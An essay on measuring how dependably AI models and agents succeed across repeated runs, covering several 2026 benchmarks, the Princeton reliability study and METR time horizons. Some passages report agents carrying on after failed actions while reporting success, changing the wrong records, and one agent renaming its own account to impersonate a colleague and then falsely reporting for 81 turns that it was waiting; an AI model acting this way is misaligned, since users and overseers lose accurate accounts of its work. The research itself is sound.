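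A rough calculation for GPT-6.2 Astra shows how small that number could be. Suppose all its mistakes fall in 7.6% of the families, or about ten of the 136. Since it is wrong in 2.2% of runs overall, it would be wrong in about 29% of its runs in those ten families. In each family, it might fail one of the four variants every time and get the other three almost entirely right, or make mistakes at random on all four. Its pass@1 and family pass^4 fit either pattern. In both cases, someone whose questions resembled the other 126 families would see almost no mistakes.

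Most of the mistakes involve pictures. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) cites the technical report's finding that errors of visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions or paths accounted for 31% of wrong answers, and miscounted objects for 23%. Pictures appear in 58% of the prompts, so the error rate on prompts with pictures must be at least about twice the rate on text-only prompts.

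Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning before answering helped much less on visual tasks than on text and symbolic ones. This may be because the model makes its mistake when it first processes the picture. If it counts four mugs as five, it can reason at length from that count and still be wrong. A product that lets the model crop and enlarge pictures might do better than these scores suggest, since the benchmark allowed no tools.

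### The choice of questions

Rojas (2026) wrote in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best model still gets about one easy question in thirteen wrong on repeated tries. This fairly describes the benchmark but is a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers selected the seed questions for their difficulty. A question that the panel models got wrong 1% of the time had an 18% chance of producing at least one failure in 20 attempts, while one they got wrong 20% of the time had a 99% chance. The filter therefore removed most of the questions that models answer dependably. Nobody can convert the score into an everyday error rate without knowing how many candidates the filter rejected and how often people ask such questions.

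The filter could also make a new model look better than it is. The panel dates from May and June 2026, so the seeds reflect the weaknesses of models from that time. A newer model may have weaknesses that no panel model shared, and the benchmark would test for them only by accident.

The makeup of the panel may also have affected the ranking. Four of its five models came from Google and Anthropic, and one came from OpenAI. If new models inherit some of their predecessors' blind spots, the benchmark contains more of the blind spots of Google's and Anthropic's models, which might have helped OpenAI's models take the first two places. The number of families also limits the ranking's precision. If each family is treated as a pass or fail, GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 92.4% has a margin of error of about 4.5 points.

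A few bad questions could account for much of the remaining shortfall. If 1% of the prompts, each in a different family, had a wrong answer key or an ambiguous picture, a flawless model would score about 96%. The researchers guarded against this. According to Faisal, at least three of four human raters answered every seed correctly. But outsiders can inspect only 112 of the 544 prompts, because the rest are private to keep them out of training data.

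The raters who checked the questions averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the 96% to 98% of the best models. The comparison is less favourable to the models than it sounds, because many human mistakes on such questions are probably lapses of attention that a second look would correct, while a model that has misread a picture may well misread it again.

### Business tasks

An agent's task can take many steps, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on Thinkingbox-Bench, their benchmark of 507 office tasks, and ran each task 20 times. The tasks are set in five invented organisations: an online shop, a hotel group, a car insurer, and the internal help desks of a bank and a consulting firm. The tasks follow the structure of real support cases, but all the names and records are synthetic.

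In each run, the agent talks to a simulated customer or employee, played by GPT-5.4-mini, who reveals some of the necessary facts only when the agent asks. The agent must follow the organisation's policy, which is about 950 to 3,700 words long, and use software tools to change the right records. At the end, a program compares the databases with the one correct outcome, and the run fails if any change is missing, wrong or extra. For example, an agent fails if it cancels the right booking but also opens a duplicate support ticket.

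| Model | pass@1 | Tasks solved at least once in 20 runs | Tasks solved in all 20 runs | Tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 16.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% | 29.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 7.5% | 10.7% |

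Kimi-K3, an open model from Moonshot AI, has the highest ceiling of the 18 models, solving 93.9% of the tasks at least once. Li and colleagues report its pass^20 as 17.6%, but they used the biased shortcut, which gives partial credit for tasks with a few failures. Kimi-K3 succeeded in all 20 runs on 68 of the 507 tasks, or 13.4%. Claude Opus 5 leads on this measure, with 47.5% by both the published figure and the strict count.

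GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 show the clearest contrast. Their pass@1 scores are within a point of each other, so they would look equal on an ordinary leaderboard. But GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 20 runs on more than three times as many tasks as Kimi-K3, while Kimi-K3 solved far more tasks at least once. A company that can check each result and try again would do better with Kimi-K3. If it has to act on the first result, the averages don't favour either model, but it can find out in advance which tasks GPT-6 Astra solves consistently and give it those.

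This is possible because GPT-6 Astra's failures are mostly systematic. It succeeded in some runs and failed in others on only a quarter of the tasks, compared with four fifths for Kimi-K3. The 147 tasks GPT-6 Astra never solved account for about 70% of its failed runs. For Kimi-K3, the share is 14%.

Broken tasks can't explain most of this difference. Kimi-K3 solved all but 31 of the tasks at least once, so an agent can solve at least 116 of the 147 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never solved, and at least 75 of the 106 that Claude Opus 5 never solved.

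A task that a model solves in all 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to 14%. If the tasks that Claude Opus 5 solved every time were each run 20 more times, it would probably fail at least once on some of them.

Success also depends on the business. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 81% of runs in the online shop but only 50% in the hotel group. The older Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 69% of runs in the shop and 8% at the car insurer. Li and colleagues suggest that models may be more familiar with standard shopping procedures. A firm that tested Claude Opus 4.6 on refunds and then used it for insurance claims would have greatly overestimated how often it would succeed.

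In the failed runs, the agent usually mishandled its tools. On average across models, in about 80% of failures the agent didn't recover from an error message, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search, and sometimes carried on as if the action had succeeded. In another 10%, the agent changed the wrong record or left the right one in the wrong state. A customer may not notice such a change until later, especially if the agent reports success. These wrong changes made up 28% of failures for OpenAI's o3-pro, an older model, but about 2% for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

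Some of the failures were not the agent's fault. Li and colleagues count server errors as failed runs, and the simulated user sometimes makes things up. In an audit of 15,000 conversations, AI judges flagged an unsupported or contradictory statement by the simulated user in about 6%. Human reviewers agreed with only about half of a sample of these flags, which suggests a true rate of around 3%.

Even a small share of runs ruined by the simulated user would matter when a test requires 20 successes in a row. If the simulated user ruined 3% of runs at random, a flawless agent would succeed in all 20 runs on only 54% of the tasks. The real effect is probably smaller, because an invented detail need not change the outcome. Fewer of the simulated user's replies were also flagged in Claude Opus 5's conversations (1.7%) than overall (6.3%).

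Other features of the test inflate the scores. On 477 of the 507 tasks, the checks don't cover what the agent tells the user, so an agent that makes the right change and then describes it wrongly still passes. The simulated user is always cooperative and never changes its mind. Li and colleagues don't claim that their tasks are a representative sample of office work. But unlike the seeds of Humanity's First Exam, tasks could be included even if no model failed them, so the scores are somewhat closer to showing how often models fail in ordinary use.

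### Programming and professional work

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drop in programming. It gave agents 284 tasks written by experienced software engineers: 124 questions about how a program works, 90 requests to write tests, and 70 requests to reorganise code without changing its behaviour. Each agent attempted every task three times. GPT-5.4 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had the best result. It succeeded in 43.5% of runs, and in all three runs on 29.2% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent, succeeded in 41.9% of runs, and also in all three runs on 29.2% of tasks.

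If GPT-5.4 had the same chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded in all three runs on only about 8% of tasks. Here too, most of its successes came from tasks it could do dependably. The gap between average and floor also varied between similar models. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 by about three points on single runs, 34.9% to 31.6%, but Opus succeeded in all three runs on 22.9% of tasks, compared with 14.4% for Sonnet.

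SWE Atlas was graded strictly, so its failures include many near misses. One question was about a program that sometimes sent email replies to the wrong user. GPT-5.4 set up a database, reproduced the fault and traced what happened to four replies. It failed the task because it never tested a reply that matched no contact, though an engineer might still have found its answer useful.

A language model checked each answer against a list of requirements, and any wrong rejections would lower the measured floor. The questions about programs have 10.5 requirements each on average, and an answer must meet all of them. If the grader wrongly rejected 1% of requirements at random, a perfect answer would fail about 10% of the time, and a perfect agent would fail at least one of three attempts about 27% of the time. Raghavendra and colleagues validated their grader, but grading errors may still explain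 part of the gap. The models tested date from the spring of 2026 or earlier, and several stronger ones have appeared since.

More recently, Sediqin and colleagues ran five models on 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional assignments, with five attempts per model at each task. They sorted the scores into three bands (fail, partial success or pass) and counted the tasks on which a model's five attempts did not all land in the same band. The share of such tasks was 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 22% for Claude Opus 5, 24% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, 28% for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A low share can also reflect consistent failure, because a model that fails a task all five times counts as stable on it.

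Claude Sonnet 4.6 also completed five runs on a larger set of 87 tasks. It passed 24 of them at least once but only 12 every time. The other 12 could have appeared as successes in a single-run test, even though the model solved them only some of the time.

A benchmark that runs each task once gives a biased list of what a model can do. On tasks where the recorded run had passed but repeat runs gave mixed results, the repeats scored on average 0.12 to 0.31 lower than the recorded run, depending on the model. Tasks recorded as failures tended to score higher on repeat runs. These changes nearly cancelled out over all tasks, so the benchmark's average was about right, but a buyer who relied on the list of passed tasks would find that the model does some of them less reliably than the list suggests.

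Five runs are too few to tell whether a task is stable. If a model passes a task 90% of the time, it will pass all five runs 59% of the time, and the task will look stable. The study's results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 illustrate this uncertainty. The model changed bands on 22 of 87 tasks, or 25%. At that rate, about 13 tasks in the 50-task sample drawn from those 87 should have varied when the researchers ran it separately, but 23 did. The researchers report both results and say that more runs would give a tighter estimate.

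The same researchers analysed public leaderboard runs on Terminal-Bench, the set of command-line tasks for agents. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 47 of the 66 tasks on its first recorded run, and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 43. Opus 5.5 passed 34 of its 47 on all five runs, while Fable 5.1 passed 22 of its 43, so the gap between them grew from 4 tasks to 12. The submissions may have used different settings and supporting software, though, so the models alone may not explain the difference.

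Across all five models in that analysis, 68 of the 180 first-run passes (38%) were unstable. On the 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, 20 of 84 (24%) were unstable. Both figures leave out server crashes and similar faults.

### Health advice

In medicine, one dangerous answer can matter more than many good ones. OpenAI included a worst-case test in HealthBench, a benchmark it released in May 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create 5,000 realistic conversations and about 48,000 criteria for grading the replies. The average score rose from 0.32 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to 0.60 for o3. OpenAI also reported large improvements on the worst-case test, which measures the expected lowest of k scores (worst-at-k), but acknowledged that more work was needed.

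OpenAI also said that its models outperformed doctors, but it compared the average quality of their written replies, not their worst replies. It noted that doctors don't usually answer patients in the style of a chatbot.

GPT-4.1 graded the answers and agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another. That is good enough for comparing averages, but the grader's random errors probably make the worst-at-k scores too low. An answer that leaves out several useful facts can also lose as many points as one that gives a single piece of harmful advice, even though the difference matters to patients.

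## Does the floor rise as models become more capable?

On tasks of fixed difficulty, more capable models usually have a higher floor. Researchers disagree about how much higher it is, and whether it rises along with average performance or needs separate work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) found that two years of rapid gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in the reliability of agents. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang et al., 2026) found nearly the opposite after replacing one model with a stronger one. The share of problems the model could ever solve rose only a little, but the stronger model solved them far more dependably.

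*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, Nature, 2024) compared older and newer models from several families, up to GPT-4, on problems such as addition, anagrams and geography questions. The newer models were right more often, but they also gave plausible wrong answers much more often, where older models had often avoided the question. Zhou and colleagues called this a loss of reliability because a user can see that a model has avoided a question but may not notice a wrong answer. They also found no level of difficulty low enough for the models to be free of errors. The newer models' answers depended less on how a question was phrased, although some pockets of variation remained.

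### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, took their definition of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It has four dimensions, each scored from 0 to 1:

- Consistency is the average of three scores. They measure whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, whether they take similar actions, and whether they use similar amounts of time and money.
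- Robustness is the agent's accuracy under some disturbance divided by its normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. The disturbances are failing tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- Predictability is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the agent's stated confidence in a run and y is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. Statisticians call the average of (c − y)² the Brier score.
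- Safety is 1 minus the share of tasks on which the agent breaks a rule, multiplied by the average severity of those violations.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers report safety separately because an average can hide a rare disaster. For example, Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports that GPT-5.5 broke a rule on 6.4% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.6 on a scale where 1 is the worst, but still had a safety score of 0.96.

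The outcome part of consistency is the closest of these measures to the pass^k of earlier sections. Each task scores (2p − 1)², where p is the observed share of runs that succeed, and the researchers average the scores over all tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all five succeed, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. The formula is symmetrical, so a task also scores 1 if all five fail.

With only five runs, this score is slightly too high for erratic agents. An agent with an even chance of success on every task should score 0, but it would average 0.2 because its five runs will sometimes agree by luck.

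According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an early version of the paper used a different formula, with a small-sample correction that was wrong for this purpose. Every task without a unanimous result scored zero, so the overall score was just the share of tasks on which all runs agreed. Four readers independently reported the mistake, and the main conclusion did not change after the formula was fixed.

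The final study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest include GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning, and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that have no known errors. The researchers ran every task five times, at temperature zero where that setting was available. In separate tests, they made tools fail with 20% probability, changed the format of the data, and reworded each task five ways to imitate hurried typing. After each task, the agents rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

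Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a problem and so vary more from run to run. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order.

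Most agents stayed accurate when tools broke or formats changed. Rewording lowered accuracy more, especially on GAIA, where the agents kept between 66% and 100% of their normal accuracy. The effect was smaller on τ-bench, perhaps because it allows only a few valid actions, which limits the damage from a misreading. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start an entirely different web search.

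Calibration improved in recent models, most clearly in Claude. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but stayed flat on GAIA, and got worse for some of the newest models. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer is well calibrated but doesn't discriminate at all, so its confidence doesn't help users find the wrong answers.

Some features of the design may have hidden part of the improvement. Reasoning models don't let users set the temperature, so the researchers ran them at the default setting, which probably makes their outputs more random than temperature zero would. Five of the six reasoning models date from 2025 or later, so this would mostly have lowered the consistency of the newer models. Most models also scored near the maximum on robustness to faults, so that third of the overall score had little room to rise. The 26 tasks on τ-bench were too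 few to detect small changes.

### Consistent failure

A model gets a consistency score of 1 on a task when every run fails, so a better model can score lower. Suppose an old model never solves a task and a new model solves it four times out of five. The new model is more useful and its floor is no lower, but its consistency score on that task is 0.36, compared with 1 for the old model.

On Princeton HAL's GAIA leaderboard, the least accurate agent succeeds in 12.9% of runs but has an outcome consistency of 0.84, the same as the most accurate agent. Most of its consistency must come from tasks it fails every time.

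The leaderboard's figures are enough to estimate pass^2, the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed. With five runs per task, the unbiased estimate of pass^2 equals accuracy minus 0.3125 × (1 − outcome consistency), assuming both figures come from the same runs. Dividing pass^2 by accuracy gives the chance that a second run would repeat a success. The GPT-5.5 row uses the accuracy from Princeton's *Agent* page for that model.

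| Agent's accuracy on GAIA | Outcome consistency | pass^2 | Chance that a success repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.9% | 0.84 | 8% | 61% |
| 25.7% | 0.82 | 20% | 78% |
| 62.8% (GPT-5.5) | 0.60 | 50% | 80% |
| 68.5% | 0.84 | 63% | 93% |
| 79.2% | 0.84 | 74% | 94% |

GPT-5.5 has the worst outcome consistency of these five agents, and the least accurate agent ties for the best. But ranking the agents by pass^2 gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy. The same runs therefore show little progress in consistency but a much higher floor for more accurate agents.

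Measuring consistency still adds information that accuracy leaves out. GPT-5.5 and the agent in the next row differ by about 6 points in accuracy but 13 points in pass^2, so a buyer who compared only accuracy would underestimate the difference between them.

Rabanser and colleagues designed their metrics to be independent of accuracy, so they intended consistent failure to receive full marks. An agent that always fails on the same tasks is easier to manage than one that fails unpredictably, because its owner can stop giving it those tasks. But this means outcome consistency measures repeatability, so a slow rise in it does not show that the floor is rising slowly.

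### The redundancy objection

One objection to the Princeton approach is that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. A model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and it is perfectly calibrated if its stated confidence is always 100%. Researchers could then work on accuracy alone.

In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues accept that this is true at 100% accuracy but deny that it matters now. Current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and the researchers expect this to continue because testers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Below 100%, two models with the same accuracy can differ in ways that matter. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks, which developers can study and users can avoid, while the other fails on different tasks each time. A model with high accuracy on the benchmark may also do much worse when someone rewords the instructions.

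The objection partly applies well before accuracy reaches 100%, though, because high accuracy limits how inconsistent an agent can be. At accuracy A, the lowest possible outcome consistency is (2A − 1)², which occurs when every task has the same success rate. Outcome consistency can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1 at 80% accuracy, but it must be at least 0.64 at 90% and at least 0.96 at 99%. The score therefore becomes less informative as accuracy rises.

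Someone who relies on the agent many times may still care about the difference. If an agent with 99% accuracy fails at random, it has only a 37% chance of completing 100 runs of a task without a failure. If it always fails on one task in a hundred and always succeeds on the others, it completes 100 runs without a failure on 99% of tasks. Both agents would have an outcome consistency of at least 0.96.

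In *New Paper*, an essay on an early version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider how accurate an agent would have to be before its reliability no longer needed separate attention. For agents that act alone where mistakes have serious consequences, they put the required accuracy between 99.9% and 99.999%, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it. An assistant whose work a person checks can be less accurate.

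They also admit that reliability isn't necessarily improving slowly just because it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If their overall reliability score kept rising at the same rate, agents would reach 100% in about three years. They don't expect that rate to hold, because they think going from 90% to 99% will be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

The size of the lag also depends on how one measures it. In the tracker's combined results for both benchmarks, overall reliability ranges from 0.69 for the least reliable agent to 0.87 for the most reliable. The distance to a perfect score falls from 0.31 to 0.13, a factor of 2.4. Between the same two agents, the share of failed runs falls from 83% to 25%, a factor of 3.3. By this measure, reliability lags behind accuracy, but not by much.

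### A stronger model on the same problems

Bi and colleagues tested models on diagnosing failures in large web services. Such a service consists of many small programs that call one another, so a fault in one may first show up as errors in another. The model receives measurements and logs from before and during the failure and has to name the component that caused it. The 90 cases come from eight public datasets, and the researchers removed cases with contradictory labels or no evidence of the fault. A run succeeds if the first component the model names is the right one. In the median case, a random guess would be right about 3% of the time.

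OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol each attempted every case three times. Each model worked in two setups. In one it could only write database queries, and in the other, Codex, it could write and run any code.

| Measure | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate with database queries | 68.5% | 84.1% |
| Average success rate in Codex | 68.9% | 87.0% |
| Cases solved in some of the three runs but not all | 32–36% | 7–8% |

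The share of cases solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 points. By subtraction, the share solved in all three runs must have risen from about half to more than three quarters. Most of the improvement in the average therefore came from cases that GPT-6 Luna already solved some of the time.

Anyone who tested GPT-6 Luna, the weaker model, only once could have been badly misled. Its three runs in Codex averaged 62%, 69% and 76%, while GPT-6.1 Sol's three runs all averaged between 86.7% and 87.8%.

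Raising the reasoning effort did not have the same effect as using a stronger model. When Bi and colleagues raised it, the models examined more components and took 1.5 to 4 times as long, but their success rates rose by only 2 to 4 points. GPT-6.1 Sol examined fewer components than GPT-6 Luna and made better use of what it found.

Three runs are too few to show that a model solves a case reliably, and the comparison covers only two models from one company. But both models had the same number of runs, so the small number of runs can't explain the fall from about a third of cases to about a thirteenth.

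### How far definitions explain the disagreement

Bi and colleagues count a case as inconsistent if its runs disagree, whether the model usually succeeds or usually fails on it. This is close to Princeton's approach, so we can apply Princeton's formula to their results. With three runs, a case with a mixed outcome scores 1/9 and any other case scores 1. Outcome consistency would then be about 0.7 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.93 for GPT-6.1 Sol. The stronger model is much more consistent even by the definition that makes progress look slow on GAIA.

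The different definitions therefore explain why Princeton's figures understate the rise in the floor, but not why consistency itself rose so much more in one study than in the other.

Part of the reason may be that the models started at different levels. When a model first becomes able to solve a kind of problem, its success rate rises from near zero towards 50%, and its consistency falls. As it improves further, its success rate approaches 100% and its consistency rises. GPT-6 Luna already solved about 85% of the cases at least once, so a better model could improve mostly by turning occasional successes into dependable ones. Many of the agents in the Princeton study succeeded on less than half of GAIA, so better agents would often have begun to solve new tasks, but only some of the time. Rabanser and colleagues also found that some models were more consistent on GAIA's hardest tasks, probably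 because they failed them every time.

This would also fit the results of Humanity's First Exam, whose questions are so easy that models differ almost entirely in their floors.

The kind of task probably matters too. In the failure cases, all the evidence is in a fixed set of files. On GAIA, agents use the open web, where they can go wrong in many ways. The Princeton researchers found more progress on τ-bench, which is also a closed environment, and suggest that reliability is harder to achieve in open ones.

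The models in the failure study are also newer than any in the Princeton study, and consistency may have increased in the latest generation for reasons other than average ability. Results on Li and colleagues' office tasks offer some evidence for this. GPT-6 Astra scored lower on average than the older GPT-5.4, but it was more consistent in both success and failure and solved nearly twice as many tasks in all 20 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, released between the two, had a lower floor than either, so a newer model from the same company is not always more dependable.

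### Time horizons

The studies discussed so far compare models on the same tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, instead measures how long a task can be before a model becomes unreliable. It records how long skilled people take on each of a large set of tasks, most of them in software, then fits a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths, in human time, at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

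In March 2025, the longest 50% horizon, meaning the length of task a model completes half the time, was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, foxphilip points out that 80% horizons, the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, are shorter but have also grown exponentially.

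The success rate behind an 80% horizon is an average over tasks of about the same length, so the horizon is not a floor over repeated runs. A user can't tell from it which of those tasks the model is likely to fail.

These lengths are uncertain, particularly for the best models. METR (2026) measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its updated task set, and estimated the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model solved nearly all of the tasks then available. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every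 version of that analysis, so the speed of progress is better established than the horizons themselves.

### The constant-failure-rate model

Most users want a success rate well above 80%. To estimate how long a task a model can complete at 99%, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose a long task is a chain of many small steps, any of which can ruin the result, and the risk of failure is the same in every minute of the task. The chance of success then falls by half with each additional stretch of a fixed length, just as a radioactive substance decays. That length is the 50% horizon, H:

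chance of success on a task of length t = 2^(−t/H)

The task length at any other success rate s is therefore H × log(1/s) / log 2. A 27-hour horizon gives the following results.

| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 32% | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | 15% | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 1.4% | 23.5 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.14% | 2.3 minutes |

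Under this model, an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks requiring more than three days of skilled work would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks requiring less than half an hour.

The 80% horizons that METR has measured are even shorter than the constant-failure-rate model predicts. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, compared with a predicted 44 minutes at 80%. For OpenAI's earlier model o3, METR measured 1 hour 32 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%, compared with a predicted 30 minutes.

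One likely reason is that tasks of the same length aren't equally risky. If some tasks contain a trap that the model often falls into, it will often fail them even when they are short, while it completes safer tasks even when they are long. The average success rate then falls quickly at first and more slowly as tasks get longer, which puts the 80% horizon further below the 50% horizon than a constant failure rate would.

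The gap widens at higher success rates. METR's curve assumes that the log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs for the task. If GPT-5's curve keeps that shape, its 99% horizon is about half a minute, while the constant-failure-rate model gives two minutes. With the same slope, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% would have an 80% horizon of about 5 hours and a 99% horizon of about 6 minutes. These are extrapolations, and the number of short tasks in the benchmark limits how well anyone can check them.

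Even the 80% figures for GPT-5 and o3 deserve some caution. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with task length. He found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were nearly equally difficult for the models, and that difficulty rose with length again beyond 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The measured 80% horizons of GPT-5 and o3 fall within the flat region, where a small difference in success rate produces a large difference in horizon, so the gap between 25 and 44 minutes may reflect a fairly small difference in performance.

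Ord's model also implies that each doubling of the horizon roughly halves the failure rate on a short task of fixed length. A tenfold reduction in failures, for example from 90% to 99% success, therefore takes about 3.3 doublings. That is one year at METR's latest rate of 3.6 months per doubling, and nearly two at the older rate of about seven months. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan also expect each tenfold reduction to be about as hard as the one before. But at the faster rate, a task that models complete 90% of the time today would reach 99.9% in about two years and 99.999% in about four, which is less discouraging than their conclusion. The calculation assumes that systematic failures become rarer as quickly as random ones, and METR's data don't show whether they do.

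Benchmark tasks are also tidier than most real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons derived from METR's data with horizons based on what OpenAI and Google have published about using AI in their own research. The benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are imprecise because Naam had to estimate the benchmark horizons from the models' general capability scores. But both are much larger than the factor of 2.3 that errors in human times might cause, and they suggest that a horizon measured on well-specified tasks is a poor guide to dependable performance elsewhere.

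### Errors on harder tasks

Users tend to give more capable models harder work, so even if the floor rises on every existing task, it may not rise on the tasks people actually assign. The kind of error also changes as tasks get harder. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues measured error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from scatter (variance) rather than bias. They tested models on tasks including multiple-choice science questions, programming and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger this share was.

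As models grew, their errors became more systematic on easy questions, but on the hardest questions the share of error from variance stayed the same or increased. The researchers also trained small models of different sizes to imitate a simple optimisation procedure, and found that bias fell faster than variance as the models got larger. They concluded that scale alone is unlikely to eliminate error from variance.

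This result is consistent with larger models being more dependable. Suppose a small model's error has a bias part of 0.30 and a variance part of 0.10, so variance accounts for 25% of the total. A larger model has a bias part of 0.04 and a variance part of 0.06, so variance accounts for 60%. The larger model's errors are much more incoherent by the study's measure, because a larger share of its error is random. But its total error is a quarter of the small model's, and its answers also vary less.

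On tasks at the edge of what models can do, the ceiling may be far above the floor. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five papers from leading AI conferences, removed the new method each had proposed, and asked a GPT-5 agent to find a method better than the existing ones. The agent made three attempts at each problem, each lasting up to 24 hours. It beat the existing methods in only one of the 15 runs, but in that run it also beat the published paper's solution. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 showed a similar gap between their best and their usual results. If the researchers had seen only the other 14 runs, they might have concluded that the GPT-5 agent couldn't do such research.

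## Why do developers work on the floor?

Developers work on the floor mainly because customers want to give models long jobs and act on the results without checking them. In ResearchGym, one run in 15 beat the published research, which is useful to a team that can test every result. An agent that handled refunds with the same success rate would be useless, because the 14 failures would reach customers too.

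### Errors in long tasks

If an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the result, it completes 100 steps only 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, it completes them 90% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate how many steps an agent can complete at a success rate s if its accuracy on each step is p:

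number of steps = ln(s) / ln(p)

If every step of a task must succeed and errors are independent, an agent with 99% accuracy per step has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. An improvement of less than one percentage point in per-step accuracy therefore lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

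The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Repairs change the result a great deal. An agent with 99% accuracy that fixes half of its mistakes completes 100 steps 61% of the time. If it fixes nine in ten, it completes them 90% of the time, the same rate as an agent with 99.9% accuracy that never fixes any.

Current agents are not good at recovering from errors. The agents in *UndoBench* (2026) completed 83.5% of tasks under normal conditions, but when faults were injected, they recovered in only 46.7% of the tasks they had completed. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of these runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. They also describe an agent that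 needed to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply.

The figures from failed runs understate agents' ability to repair their mistakes, because they leave out every run in which an agent fixed its mistake and went on to succeed. The runs also came from older systems, and an AI model annotated them.

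Stronger models don't necessarily correct a larger share of their mistakes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, cites a comparison of three models in which the weakest, GPT-3.5, corrected 26.8% of its mistakes and the strongest corrected 16.7%. The strongest model still finished with far fewer mistakes because it started with 6% of its answers wrong, compared with 34% for GPT-3.5. The few mistakes a strong model makes may be the hardest to notice.

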